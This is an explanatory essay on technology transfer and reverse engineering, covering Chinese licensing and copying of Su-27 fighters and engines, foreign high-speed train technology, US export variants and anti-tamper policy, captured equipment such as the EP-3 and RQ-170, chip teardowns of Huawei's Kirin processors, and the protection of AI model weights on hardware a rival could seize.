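Chinese aircraft factories had already tried working without the seller's help. *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) describes how the Shenyang factory built the J-6, a version of the Soviet MiG-19. The factory chose to make the tooling and assemble the aircraft alone, even though Soviet assistance was available. The fighters it built between 1958 and 1961 were so bad that the air force never received them.

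In 1961 the Soviet Union licensed the newer MiG-21 to China, and a year later the two countries stopped cooperating. China had three complete aircraft, 20 kits and only part of the technical documents. Shenyang's engineers filled the gaps by reverse engineering, and later designed their own air intake because the Soviet manufacturing documents lacked the information for it. Their version, the J-7, first flew in 1966 but was not approved for mass production until 1979.

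The Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution disrupted Chinese industry in those years, so the delays weren't due only to the lack of Soviet help. But with full documents and Russian technicians on call, Shenyang later learned to build the far more complicated Su-27 in about four years.

### From the Su-27 to the J-11

China began by buying finished Su-27s. FAS counts 48, delivered in 1992 and 1996 for $1.7 billion, while FlightGlobal counts 50. According to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, Chinese officials said in 1995 that China did not want more finished aircraft but would pay for a licence to assemble its own Su-27s.

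Accounts date the resulting contract to 1995 or 1996 and put its price at between $2 billion and $2.7 billion. It allowed Shenyang to build up to 200 aircraft, called J-11s. Aviation Week's *Shenyang J-11/J-15/J-16* gives the production period as 15 years. China could not export the aircraft without Russian consent. Russia would supply the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) and would not license China to make them. FlightGlobal reported that the Russian plant would eventually provide about 30 percent of each aircraft, so Shenyang was expected under the contract to learn to make most of the rest.

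Shenyang received the manufacturing documents in 1997 and assembled its first two J-11s in December 1998. The workmanship was so poor that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. Tupolev had no such help from Boeing when it copied the B-29. Shenyang finished only five aircraft in the first three years, but Saunders and Wiseman judge that by 2002 it was building J-11s to a high standard. As Shenyang learned to make more of the parts, the Russian supplier included fewer of them in each kit.

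By late 2004 Russia had delivered 105 kits, and Shenyang had turned 95 of them into aircraft for the air force. The other 95 aircraft in the contract never followed. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that during negotiations over another round of production, it came out that Chinese engineers were secretly reverse engineering the aircraft to build their own version, the J-11B. Russia then cancelled the rest of the order, according to Saunders and Wiseman.

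Chinese officials said instead that the licensed Su-27 no longer met the air force's needs. Saunders and Wiseman find this odd, because the air force was still flying many older fighters. The explanation may be partly true, since the Su-27 had entered Soviet service in 1985 and China had been receiving the more advanced Su-30MKK since 2000.

For the J-11B, Chinese engineers set out to replace the three systems that Russia had refused to license. Russia had withheld the manufacturing instructions, but the engineers could examine the systems in finished Su-27s. Chinese industry sources claimed that about 90 percent of the J-11B's parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. The true share may have been lower, since from 2008 the Russian authorities several times arrested Chinese citizens trying to smuggle out spare parts for the Su-27. The J-11B entered service in 2008, 23 years after the Su-27.

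Russia demanded that China stop the copying and guarantee not to repeat it. China replied that the J-11B was a new aircraft, with better avionics, better weapons and composite materials. In February 2009 Mikhail Pogosyan, the head of Sukhoi, which designed the Su-27, said that the Russians were "in discussions with China on this issue", as domain-b's *Chinese J-11B a copy of the Su-27SK, say Russian officials* (2009) reported. The two governments settled the dispute in the early 2010s. Russia then sold China 24 Su-35s, a more advanced fighter, which arrived between December 2016 and 2018, according to AIN's *China’s PLAAF* (2022).

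### The engine took longer than the airframe

Shenyang had mastered the Su-27's airframe by 2002, but Chinese fighters kept using Russian engines for most of the next two decades. Russia did not license the Su-27's AL-31F engine for production in China, but sold China many of them, so Chinese engineers had plenty to study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dependence on Russian Aircraft Engines Could Prompt China to ‘Fix Their … Problem’* reports that Russia delivered nearly 4,000 military aircraft engines of all types to China between 1992 and 2019.

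Saunders and Wiseman thought the Chinese alternative, the WS-10A, was probably the product of substantial reverse engineering. Other accounts trace it mainly to the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine. The WS-10A came close to the AL-31F's performance but took twice as long to reach the same thrust, which could be fatal for a pilot who had to restart an engine in flight. In 2009 the head of AVIC, the state aviation company, admitted the WS-10A's quality was unsatisfactory.

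China fitted the WS-10 to different fighters at different times. Chinese media reported that factories had made 266 of the engines for the J-11 programme between 2010 and 2012. The J-10, a smaller fighter that Chinese engineers designed with Israeli help, got the engine later. Janes (2020), the defence publisher, found that all of the roughly 300 main-production J-10s built by 2018 appeared to have Russian engines, and that a new one with a Chinese engine appeared on state television in March 2020. The J-20 stealth fighter began switching to Chinese engines by September 2019, according to Janes (2022). StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020) claims that all new Chinese fighters had WS-10s by 2019, which is probably slightly too early.

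China's larger aircraft still depended on Russian engines. Exovera counts 463 Russian D-30KP-2 engines supplied for Chinese bombers and transports between 2009 and 2020, despite earlier reports that a Chinese copy would make them unnecessary. In July 2024, Janes (2024) wrote that China still relied heavily on Russian engines but might rely on them less "perhaps over the coming decade". If that is right, China in 2026 can make the engines for its new fighters but probably still needs Russian ones for some of its bombers and transports.

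A licence for the AL-31F might have helped less than expected, because China's engine industry had too little capacity to absorb foreign technology to make full use of even a generous licence. In 1975 Britain sold China 50 Rolls-Royce Spey jet engines with full production rights, and Rolls-Royce provided manufacturing facilities and expertise in testing. By 2011 only one type of Chinese military aircraft used the Spey or its Chinese version. Cheung and colleagues attribute the industry's poor record partly to a shortage of experienced engineers and partly to leaders who gave priority to nuclear weapons and missiles. China spent only 150 million yuan over 20 years on developing one earlier engine, about 5 percent of the cost of a comparable Western programme.

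### What the train makers handed over

China's railway ministry bought its high-speed trains from four foreign firms at about the same time. *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) explains that Liu Zhijun, who became minister in 2003, wanted to expand the network as quickly as possible. Between 2004 and 2006 his ministry typically signed two contracts with each supplier, one for the trains and one for the technology to make them. Bombardier's train became the CRH1, Kawasaki's the CRH2, Siemens's the CRH3 and Alstom's the CRH5.

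Kawasaki's contract covered 60 trains based on a Japanese Shinkansen, and technology worth 600 million yuan for a CSR factory in Qingdao. CSR and CNR were the two state-owned train makers. Four of their subsidiaries received everything needed to manufacture complete trains, while others learned to make particular parts. Mitsubishi, Hitachi and ABB were among the firms that supplied technology for traction motors, brakes and pantographs, the arms that collect current from overhead wires.

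Under a typical transfer contract, Chinese and foreign engineers jointly adapted the train to Chinese conditions, and the Chinese firm got access to blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training for its engineers. The suppliers did not transfer the design principles or the data behind them. Lin and colleagues write that Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" of building trains.

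Tupolev's engineers had to work out how to manufacture a finished design, while the Chinese engineers knew how to manufacture the train but had to reverse engineer its design if they wanted to change it.

The Chinese government planned for domestic firms to master the imported technology, improve on it and build internationally competitive Chinese brands, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Procurement rules supported this goal. China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track* reports that, under a 2006 national technology plan, Chinese companies got preferential treatment in bids for government contracts if they owned the technology and the intellectual property.

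In February 2008, China's railway and science ministries agreed to develop trains that could run at 350 km/h. The imported technology was designed for 250 km/h. The Chinese-designed Fuxing family of trains, which can run at 350 km/h, entered service in 2017. Prototypes of a faster successor, the CR450, appeared in 2024.

Ownership of the later designs is disputed. Lin and colleagues explain that Chinese firms could not patent the technology they had received but could patent their own improvements to it. Kawasaki threatened legal action in 2011 when CSR planned to seek foreign patents on a faster train. ITIF, an American think tank that wants governments to restrict Chinese rail firms, accuses those firms in *Heading Off Track* (2021) of benefiting from stolen intellectual property and huge subsidies.

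But the foreign firms had agreed to teach Chinese factories how to build their trains, so calling that transfer theft is misleading. It is less clear how much a licensee must change before a design becomes its own, partly because that depends on contracts that outsiders usually cannot read.

### Measuring the effect on patents

Chinese rail patents multiplied after the foreign contracts, but patents were multiplying in almost every Chinese industry. Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the contracts using records of Chinese patents from 1996 onwards, sorted by city and type of technology. They treated the 25 cities with CSR or CNR subsidiaries as the recipients of foreign technology.

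Their averages per city show how the method works:

| | Railway-related patents, 2004 | 2010 | Growth | Other patents, 2004 | 2010 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving cities | 63 | 384 | 6.1 times | 1,604 | 5,759 | 3.6 times |
| Other cities | 12 | 53 | 4.5 times | 243 | 858 | 3.5 times |

In the receiving cities, railway-related patents grew about 1.71 times as much as other patents. In the other cities the factor was 1.29, perhaps because railway building encouraged invention everywhere. Dividing 1.71 by 1.29 gives 1.33, so patents in the licensed technologies grew about a third more in the receiving cities than expected from the growth in other cities and of other patents. Economists call this a triple difference, because it compares years, cities and technologies.

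Lin and colleagues put the increase at 42 percent, using data for every year and adjusting for separate trends in each city and technology. They estimated it on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion gives about 53 percent. When they excluded patents by CSR, CNR and their certified suppliers, the increase was still 20 percent, so other firms seem to have learned something too. They also repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen technologies in place of the licensed ones, and found a significant increase only three times.

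The gains by outside firms occurred almost entirely in cities whose universities had already patented in related fields. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity. The published version of the study, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), adds that productivity and revenue also grew faster at nearby firms.

The method rules out a patent boom as the whole explanation, whether nationwide, limited to railway technology or limited to the receiving cities. But it cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from anything else that affected railway technology in those cities after 2004. Some of the increase may have come from government funding, which from 2008 supported research that usually involved CSR or CNR subsidiaries. Patent counts also do not show how far behind Chinese trains would have been without the contracts,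 and many of the patents covered small adaptations.

The study also does not show what happened to the sellers. ITIF puts the world market share of CRRC, formed by the merger of CSR and CNR, at 70 percent, and estimates that foreign firms would have had twice as many American rail patents if CRRC's share had been 15 percent. That estimate comes from an organisation arguing for restrictions. In an article for LSE, Lin and colleagues treated the effect of Chinese competition on foreign innovation as an open question.

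### Why the sellers agreed

The train makers could see that they might be teaching a future competitor. But the ministry was a single buyer with a huge order, and each firm knew that if it refused, another might accept. According to a story often told in China, Siemens asked too much in the first round in 2004, won nothing and came back the next year with a much lower price.

Suppose a seller would make a profit *G* from a licence but later lose *L* to the competitor it had trained. Let *p* be the probability that, if it refuses, the buyer gets equally good technology elsewhere and becomes just as strong a competitor. The seller can expect *G* − *L* if it signs and −*pL* if it refuses, so signing is better when

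G > (1 − p)L

If signing brings a profit of €100 million and a later loss of €400 million, a firm with no rivals would refuse, because *p* is zero and signing would leave it €300 million worse off. If *p* is 80 percent, refusing saves a firm only €80 million on average, which is less than the €100 million profit, so it does better to sign. Four such firms would all be better off if they all refused, but each has a reason to sign.

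A monopolist does not face this pressure if the buyer cannot develop the technology itself. The seller can supply finished trains and keep the drawings. Similarly, an AI developer with no close competitor could sell access to its model but refuse to hand over the weights or training methods. If it had several equally capable competitors, it might lose the customer to one that agreed to share them.

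Russia granted the Su-27 licence mainly because it needed money, badly enough to give little weight to losses that lay years ahead. It was in such economic trouble that it accepted poor-quality goods in part payment for weapons, and according to The National Interest, some of the payment for the Su-27s came as food. Competition between sellers explains this licence less well, because Western governments had banned most arms sales to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, leaving Russia as by far China's largest source of advanced weapons.

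The people who negotiated the licence also had different interests from the Russian state. Saunders and Wiseman report that Sukhoi's head, Mikhail Simonov, made the deal without Moscow's approval and presented it to the government as already done. His company would get much of the income, while the air force and the rest of the arms industry would share the disadvantages of a stronger China.

Ukraine also had Soviet aircraft to sell, so China could obtain a design even if Russia refused to supply it. Around 2000, Ukraine sold China a prototype of the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, and Chinese engineers used it as the template for their J-15. Saunders and Wiseman describe Ukraine as an important source of Russian equipment that China could not get directly.

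Russia had a stronger position in engines and acted more like a monopolist, selling China the AL-31F but not the right to make it. An unnamed military insider told the South China Morning Post that Russia had asked China to buy more Su-35s in exchange for engine deals, and that such demands made it impossible for China to keep relying on the Russian engine.

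## Weaker export versions and anti-tamper protection

Even without a licence, Chinese engineers could study the AL-31F engines that Russia sold them. A seller can reveal less of a design by leaving its best technology out of the export variant, or by keeping that technology in and adding anti-tamper protection to make it hard to examine. Anti-tamper protection also helps with weapons the owner never sells but may lose.

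### What sellers leave out

The Soviet Union kept its best equipment for its own forces. The T-72M, an export version of the T-72 tank, had simpler turret armour than tanks built for the Soviet army at the same time. Iraqi T-72 crews in the 1991 Gulf War also fired a type of steel round that the Soviet army had long since replaced. The MiG-23MS, a fighter for Middle Eastern customers, had the weaker radar of the older MiG-21 and could not fire the longer-range missiles that Soviet MiG-23s carried.

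Egypt bought MiG-23s in the 1970s, fell out with Moscow and passed some of them to the United States and China. Engineers in both countries could examine the airframe, the engine and the swing wing, but not the better radar, which the Soviet Union had left out of the export version. Selling a weaker version protects the components that the seller leaves out, but not the technology that remains in it.

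The United States often withholds software. A customer can fly a fighter without its source code, the human-readable text of its programs, but needs the code to change how the aircraft works. Britain contributed about $2 billion to developing the F-35 fighter, and in 2006 it threatened to leave the programme unless it could operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. The two governments reached an agreement, but in 2009 an American official said no partner country would get the source code.

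Customers may also refuse a weaker product. Around 1980, the American manufacturer General Dynamics built the F-16/79, an F-16 with an older engine, for countries to which the US government did not want to sell the standard fighter. The government then relaxed its policy, and nobody ordered the F-16/79. As with licences, a seller can hold back more when the buyer has no other supplier. American officials assessing a sensitive sale in advance must report whether foreign suppliers offer comparable systems, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, part of the US arms-sales manual.

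### How a weapon can resist examination

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives two examples of anti-tamper techniques. One is to encrypt software, which scrambles its instructions so that only a device with the right secret key can read them. The other is to cover a chip with a thin opaque coating that is hard to remove without badly damaging the chip. Designers can combine the two, so that a rival who gets through the coating finds only scrambled data.

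Some devices also erase their key if someone opens them. The maker seals the electronics in a case with sensors and stores the key in memory that needs constant power. When the sensors detect that the case has been opened, a circuit cuts that power. The customer's technicians can't open the case either, so they replace a faulty module with a spare and send the faulty one back to the seller's depot.

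According to GAO, anti-tamper techniques are meant to delay or discourage reverse engineering and the development of countermeasures. Copying remains possible, but a delay can be enough if the technology is out of date by the time a rival understands it.

### How the United States decides what to protect

The US military has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999. The programme manager, the official in charge of developing a weapon, decides what needs protection. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* divides the work into identifying the critical information, assessing the risk to it, and protecting it. Critical information means the parts of a system that give American forces a technical advantage they would lose if a rival obtained those parts. It can include software and hardware in training or maintenance equipment as well as in the weapon itself.

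The Department of Defense's directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) now governs the programme and covers both American and export versions of a weapon. It makes the Air Force responsible for technical guidance and calls for evaluators independent of the programme to test the protection.

Exports face two further checks. Officials may not offer a foreign government a system with critical information until the anti-tamper office has approved a protection plan in writing. The programme must then complete testing at least 60 days before the hardware leaves the country, and the office must accept the results. The policy is also meant to make additional exports possible, according to an official quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-tamper technologies seek to keep critical military systems data* (2010).

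### What the auditors found

Programme managers disagreed widely about what was critical. One listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated an entire system as one critical technology, but the agency identified about 15 within it. In a third case, two military services used the same technology, but at first only one protected it.

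This last mistake is serious because a rival needs to examine only the least protected system. If five programmes use the same component, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of recognising it as critical, the chance that all five protect it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

Four years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that the problem persisted. The Army and Navy defined critical information differently, and the Defense Department had still not issued detailed instructions for all its branches. Intelligence agencies sometimes gave a programme contradictory assessments of how well foreign countries could reverse engineer its technology. Four of the five programmes that had experience choosing protection had difficulty judging how much was enough.

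The 2015 directive provided some of the missing direction, but conference slides from the defence-industry association NDIA (2023) still showed that more than one policy document defined critical information.

Anti-tamper protection could also damage the system it was meant to protect. GAO described a programme that adopted a general-purpose coating, which made its system malfunction. A national laboratory's proposed remedy then melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked.

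### The cost of protection

In the 2004 review, one programme estimated that anti-tamper protection would account for about 10 percent of its unit cost, and another estimated about 10 percent of its budget. A third expected to spend $87 million protecting two technologies, half of it on testing, and said the work might take five years. It planned to do the work only if the government approved the system for export. These estimates come from a few programmes that GAO did not name, so they show that costs can be substantial but not what is typical.

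Anti-tamper protection also slows repairs for customers. Suppose an air force has 40 fighters that each fly 20 hours a month, and a sealed module fails once in every 400 flying hours. Two modules will fail in an average month. If local technicians could repair each one in two weeks, about one would be out of service at any time. If repairs at the seller's depot take four months, about eight will be out of service, and the air force must buy that many spares or ground some of its aircraft.

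Because the customer depends on the depot, the seller can also stop repairs during a dispute. A customer that fears this may prefer another supplier or develop its own equipment. South Korea built its own fighter radar after the United States refused in 2015 to transfer the technology.

### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that intercepted radio and radar signals. The EP-3E made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), only one member of the crew had ever taken part in an in-flight drill for destroying secret equipment. The crew threw some material out of a hatch, stamped on laptops and found the fire axe too blunt to be much use. They wrecked displays and controls but left the most critical parts, the tuners and signal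 processors.

The U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, a secret 2001 report that Edward Snowden later leaked, rated the damage to American encryption as low. The designers of the encryption devices had assumed that rivals would sometimes capture them. A captured device cannot decipher messages without the current key, which American forces normally changed every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, American forces had replaced every key except one for GPS, which had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks to replace.

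The equipment for intercepting signals had no such safeguard and was protected only if the crew destroyed it in time. The investigators presumed that China had obtained all the data and software on the two most sensitive portable computers. They rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium, meaning significant but recoverable with concerted effort, and the damage to overall American signals intelligence against China as low.

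New keys protected American messages but did not hide how the encryption devices worked. The investigators thought China might study and imitate American methods, which would make its own communications harder to read.

The material the crew left on board is well documented, but what China learned from it is not. The ratings are worst-case estimates, based on the assumption that China would exploit everything fully. As of July 2001, American intelligence had detected no resulting changes in Chinese communications. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* confirms that China stripped the aircraft of classified equipment, which does not prove that Chinese engineers could reproduce it.

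### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. President Obama acknowledged the loss and asked for the drone back. Iran claimed to have brought it down with electronic warfare, while the United States blamed a technical malfunction, as NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* reports. Iran also claimed to have decoded the drone's data, and in 2013 it broadcast what it said was footage from the drone's camera. Even if the footage is genuine, it doesn't show whether Iran defeated any encryption, because the recording may not have been encrypted.

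Iran later built drones similar in shape to the RQ-170. Israel shot one down in February 2018 after it flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israeli officials called it a copy of the RQ-170, and experts who examined images of the wreckage saw a strong resemblance to Iran's Saeqeh drone, according to The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy*. Ynetnews' *Iran’s ‘mini B-2’* instead identifies it as a related model, the Shahed-141.

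The resemblance is good evidence that Iran copied the outline, which its engineers could measure, but there is much less evidence that it copied the stealth materials, sensors or software. An analyst told Defense News (2018) that the Saeqeh had a piston engine and a propeller, while another Iranian copy, the Shahed 171, was supposed to have a jet engine. Janes' *Iran unveils new version of armed stealth UAV* describes a Saeqeh displayed with no apparent targeting system and with four missiles under its body, where they would make it much easier for radar to detect.

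Industry sources in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* dismissed Iran's supposed copies as cheap mockups, which may be true of some display models but not of the drone that reached Israel. American forces later destroyed a Shahed-171 during strikes on Iran, according to UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone*. Its existence does not show that it performed like the original. Ynetnews reports that Iran has rarely used its stealth drones in combat, so there are few chances to judge them.

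### Why successful protection is hard to see

Even if Iran failed to match the Sentinel, anti-tamper protection may not be the reason. The US government has not disclosed what protection the drone had, and Iran may have lacked the necessary materials and factories. When protection does defeat a rival's engineers, they have little reason to announce it, and the owner may never find out. An owner that did find out would probably keep quiet to avoid telling other rivals which techniques work.

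Public evidence supports conclusions about what anti-tamper protection costs and how officials manage it, but not about how often it succeeds. GAO's 2008 review did not evaluate whether any programme's protection was sufficient, and programmes record their anti-tamper decisions in classified documents. According to CBS News, the censored Navy report on the EP-3 that journalists first obtained contained no assessment of the damage from lost secrets.

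### AI models on hardware that a rival can seize

A developer that installs a model on a drone or a foreign server risks losing the weights along with the machine. A rival that captured a radar would have to build its own copy, but one that captured a model could copy the weights directly. The developer can limit the loss by installing a small model that does only the job required, the equivalent of an export variant, and keeping its best model at home. Developers can restrict an AI service in a similar way.

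It can also encrypt the weights and store the key elsewhere, so that a rival that seizes the machine while it is switched off can't read them. A typical modern key has 256 bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to try.

In practice, a machine has to decrypt a large model's weights to run the model. A server can request the key over a network each time it starts, and the owner can refuse the request if the server has been seized. A drone that must restart while an enemy is jamming its radio has to carry the key. If the drone is captured, the weights are safe only if it erases the key before the enemy can extract it.

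The owner also cannot recover from a loss the way American forces did after the EP-3 landing, by issuing new keys that made the captured ones useless. A rival with decrypted weights can use them indefinitely, so the owner has to wait for the model to become outdated. If the owner replaces its model every four months and the rival takes a year to extract the weights, the rival gets a model three generations old. If extraction takes a month, the model may still be the owner's latest.

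While a foreign server is running, whoever controls the building may also be able to extract the weights. Confidential computing is intended to prevent this by processing data inside a sealed part of the chip. The processor encrypts what it sends to the server's main memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. It also blocks other programs on the machine, including the operating system, from reading the protected data.

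The owner of the weights first asks the processor for an attestation, a statement of what software is running and on what kind of chip. The processor signs the statement with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the software is what the owner expected, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Academic researchers described physical attacks on such systems in 2025 and 2026. They placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory, and in some cases recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with one of these keys could forge an attestation and trick the owner into sending the weights to an unprotected machine. Chip makers replied that they had not designed the protection to withstand such physical access. A government that seizes a data centre has that access and plenty of time to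 use it.

An owner can add guards and locked rooms. GAO reported that one American weapons programme, whose anti-tamper technique was not ready in time, would have US personnel lock the equipment in a protected room whenever it was in use abroad. Defence officials considered this less reliable than anti-tamper protection. Guards may stop a thief or a dishonest technician, but probably not a host government that seizes the building.

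## What taking a chip apart shows and what it does not

Anyone can buy a phone or computer chip in a shop, and few of these chips have the opaque coatings that protect some weapons. A modern chip is a small rectangle of silicon, called a die, with billions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) under a stack of metal wiring. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on how engineers recover circuits from such hardware.

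### From the package to the circuit diagram

Technicians first remove the package, the casing that protects the die. Most packages are plastic and can be dissolved with acid. Under an ordinary microscope, technicians can then measure the die, read any markings and often recognise large blocks such as memory. This takes only hours, and the equipment is fairly cheap.

Next, technicians usually cut through all the layers of one die, which destroys it. An electron microscope then shows how thick each layer is and how closely the wires and transistors are packed. Technicians can also identify the materials, because each chemical element gives off characteristic X-rays when electrons hit it.

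To recover the circuit, technicians remove the layers of a fresh die one at a time with acid, polishing or an ion beam. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below. Each electron microscope image covers so little area that a single layer can take up to 1,000 images, according to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on attacks that use hardware reverse engineering, so a chip with twelve layers could take 12,000. Technicians can't restore a layer after a mistake, so perfect results require several specimens.

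Software then aligns the images, identifies the wires and transistors, and traces the connections. The result is a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates (small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR) and how they connect. Dust or leftover metal can be mistaken for a connection, so people still have to correct the software's work by hand. Even a perfect netlist has no labels, so engineers must work out which gates add numbers and which control memory.

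The equipment for the whole process costs millions of dollars. Karadağ and colleagues found that academic papers mostly cover chip generations introduced between 1999 and 2010, and that only four deal with the type of transistor that came into use around 2012. Commercial and government laboratories may be well ahead of the published work, but they have reasons to keep their methods secret. Most public findings about recent phone chips come from die photographs and measurements of the die's features, which are much easier to obtain than a full netlist.

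### Copying chips under American law

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a chip's layout from copying for ten years. It also allows anyone to reproduce the layout to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it, and to use what they learn in an original layout. A competitor can therefore photograph every layer of a chip and sell a rival product, provided it does not simply copy the layout.

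The Act did not protect against copying in the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, engineers at the American computer company DEC etched a message on a processor for their VAX computers, in imperfect Russian, that meant roughly "VAX, when you care enough to steal the very best", a play on a greeting-card slogan. Soviet planners had already copied IBM's mainframes. The message is good evidence that DEC's engineers expected someone to put their chip under a microscope too, but it does not show what any Soviet engineer learned from the chip.

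### What the finished chip leaves out

A factory makes chips on a silicon disc, called a wafer, in hundreds of steps, many of which leave little trace. For example, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material to print a pattern, then washes the coating off. Analysts can infer part of the order of the steps, because an upper layer must have come after the one beneath it. They cannot tell the temperature, gas pressure and duration of each step from the finished chip, since several combinations may produce layers that look the same. They also cannot be certain which machines the factory used or how its suppliers purified the chemicals. A copier who lacks this knowledge has to find it by experiment.

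The chip also gives no indication of yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a simple model gives the yield as

Y = e^(−AD)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take a die of 1.07 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent of the dies work, but with one defect per square centimetre only 34 percent do.

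Processing a wafer costs about the same in either case. If it costs $12,000 and the wafer holds 600 dies, each working chip costs about $22 at the higher yield and $58 at the lower one. A laboratory could examine a working chip from each factory and find no difference. Examining a thousand more would not reveal the yield, because the factories have thrown away the chips that failed.

### TechInsights and the Kirin 9000S

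TSMC in Taiwan made Huawei's best phone processors until American export rules barred it from supplying the Chinese electronics company. At the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without disclosing how powerful its chip was, The Express Tribune reported.

TechInsights, a firm that sells analyses of chips, published its first findings after about a day's work. The chip was a Kirin 9000S with a die of 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than that of its TSMC-made predecessor, the Kirin 9000. TechInsights concluded that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made it with N+2, its second 7-nanometre process. ("7-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part.) TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* also describes a different layout, which includes home-grown processor cores.

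The most surprising conclusion was that SMIC had done this without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. These older machines can print wires no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. To make finer patterns with DUV, a factory must build them up in several rounds, which is called multiple patterning.

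This conclusion rests partly on evidence from outside the chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Without that fact, analysts would have found it harder to rule out EUV from the finished wires.

Multiple patterning costs more. It also tends to reduce yield, because each round must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The main dispute therefore became what share of SMIC's chips worked. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told Congress in September 2023 that her department had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. TechInsights later sold reports on the chip's process flow and the electrical behaviour of its individual transistors, but examining a working chip could not establish the yield. Yole Group's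 separate teardown, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, included a manufacturing cost analysis, which would depend on the yield its analysts assumed.

Huawei now says it has shipped more than 100 million Kirin processors since 2023, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. If that is true, Huawei can get chips made at the scale Raimondo doubted, but the yield is still unknown. If all those chips were the size of the Kirin 9000S, SMIC would have needed about 185,000 wafers at a 90 percent yield, or about 485,000 at 34 percent. A government willing to pay for the wasted wafers could get the same number of phones even at the lower yield.

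### Later Kirin chips

Teardowns have identified more conclusively which process SMIC used. Many observers expected a 6-nanometre chip in Huawei's next flagship series, the Mate 70, but TechInsights found another 7-nanometre one (PhoneArena, *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*). A year later, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030. It packed transistors more densely than N+2 but remained well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

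China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list that October, according to Particle News. Another laboratory, the research firm SemiAnalysis, has since measured the same chip and found wires 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre, according to James (2026) in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*. That is closer than on Intel's much newer 18A process, yet SMIC's transistor density was 38 percent lower. Judged by wire spacing alone, SMIC would have ranked ahead of Intel. The chip was also much less energy-efficient than foreign competitors, according to Lee (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

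In September 2026 Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two dies. Photographs show that each die measures about 121 square millimetres, with most of the computing circuits on one and memory on the other, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, had said that the equivalent transistor density would rise from about 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre. If she divided the transistors on both dies by the area of one, each die would average only 119 million per square millimetre, and the gain would come entirely from the second die, not from smaller transistors.

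Huawei has not named the process used for either die (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). One commentator attributed the computing die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2, and guessed that many chips fail during stacking, reasoning that Huawei puts the processor only in its most expensive phones. The choice of phones is weak evidence of stacking failures, since a company may reserve its best processor for expensive phones just to make them more attractive.

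### Reverse engineering a lithography machine

An EUV machine is much harder to copy than a chip layout. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Much of the account comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

According to them, the project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from both EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. The graduates learn how the components are designed, but not how the suppliers make them.

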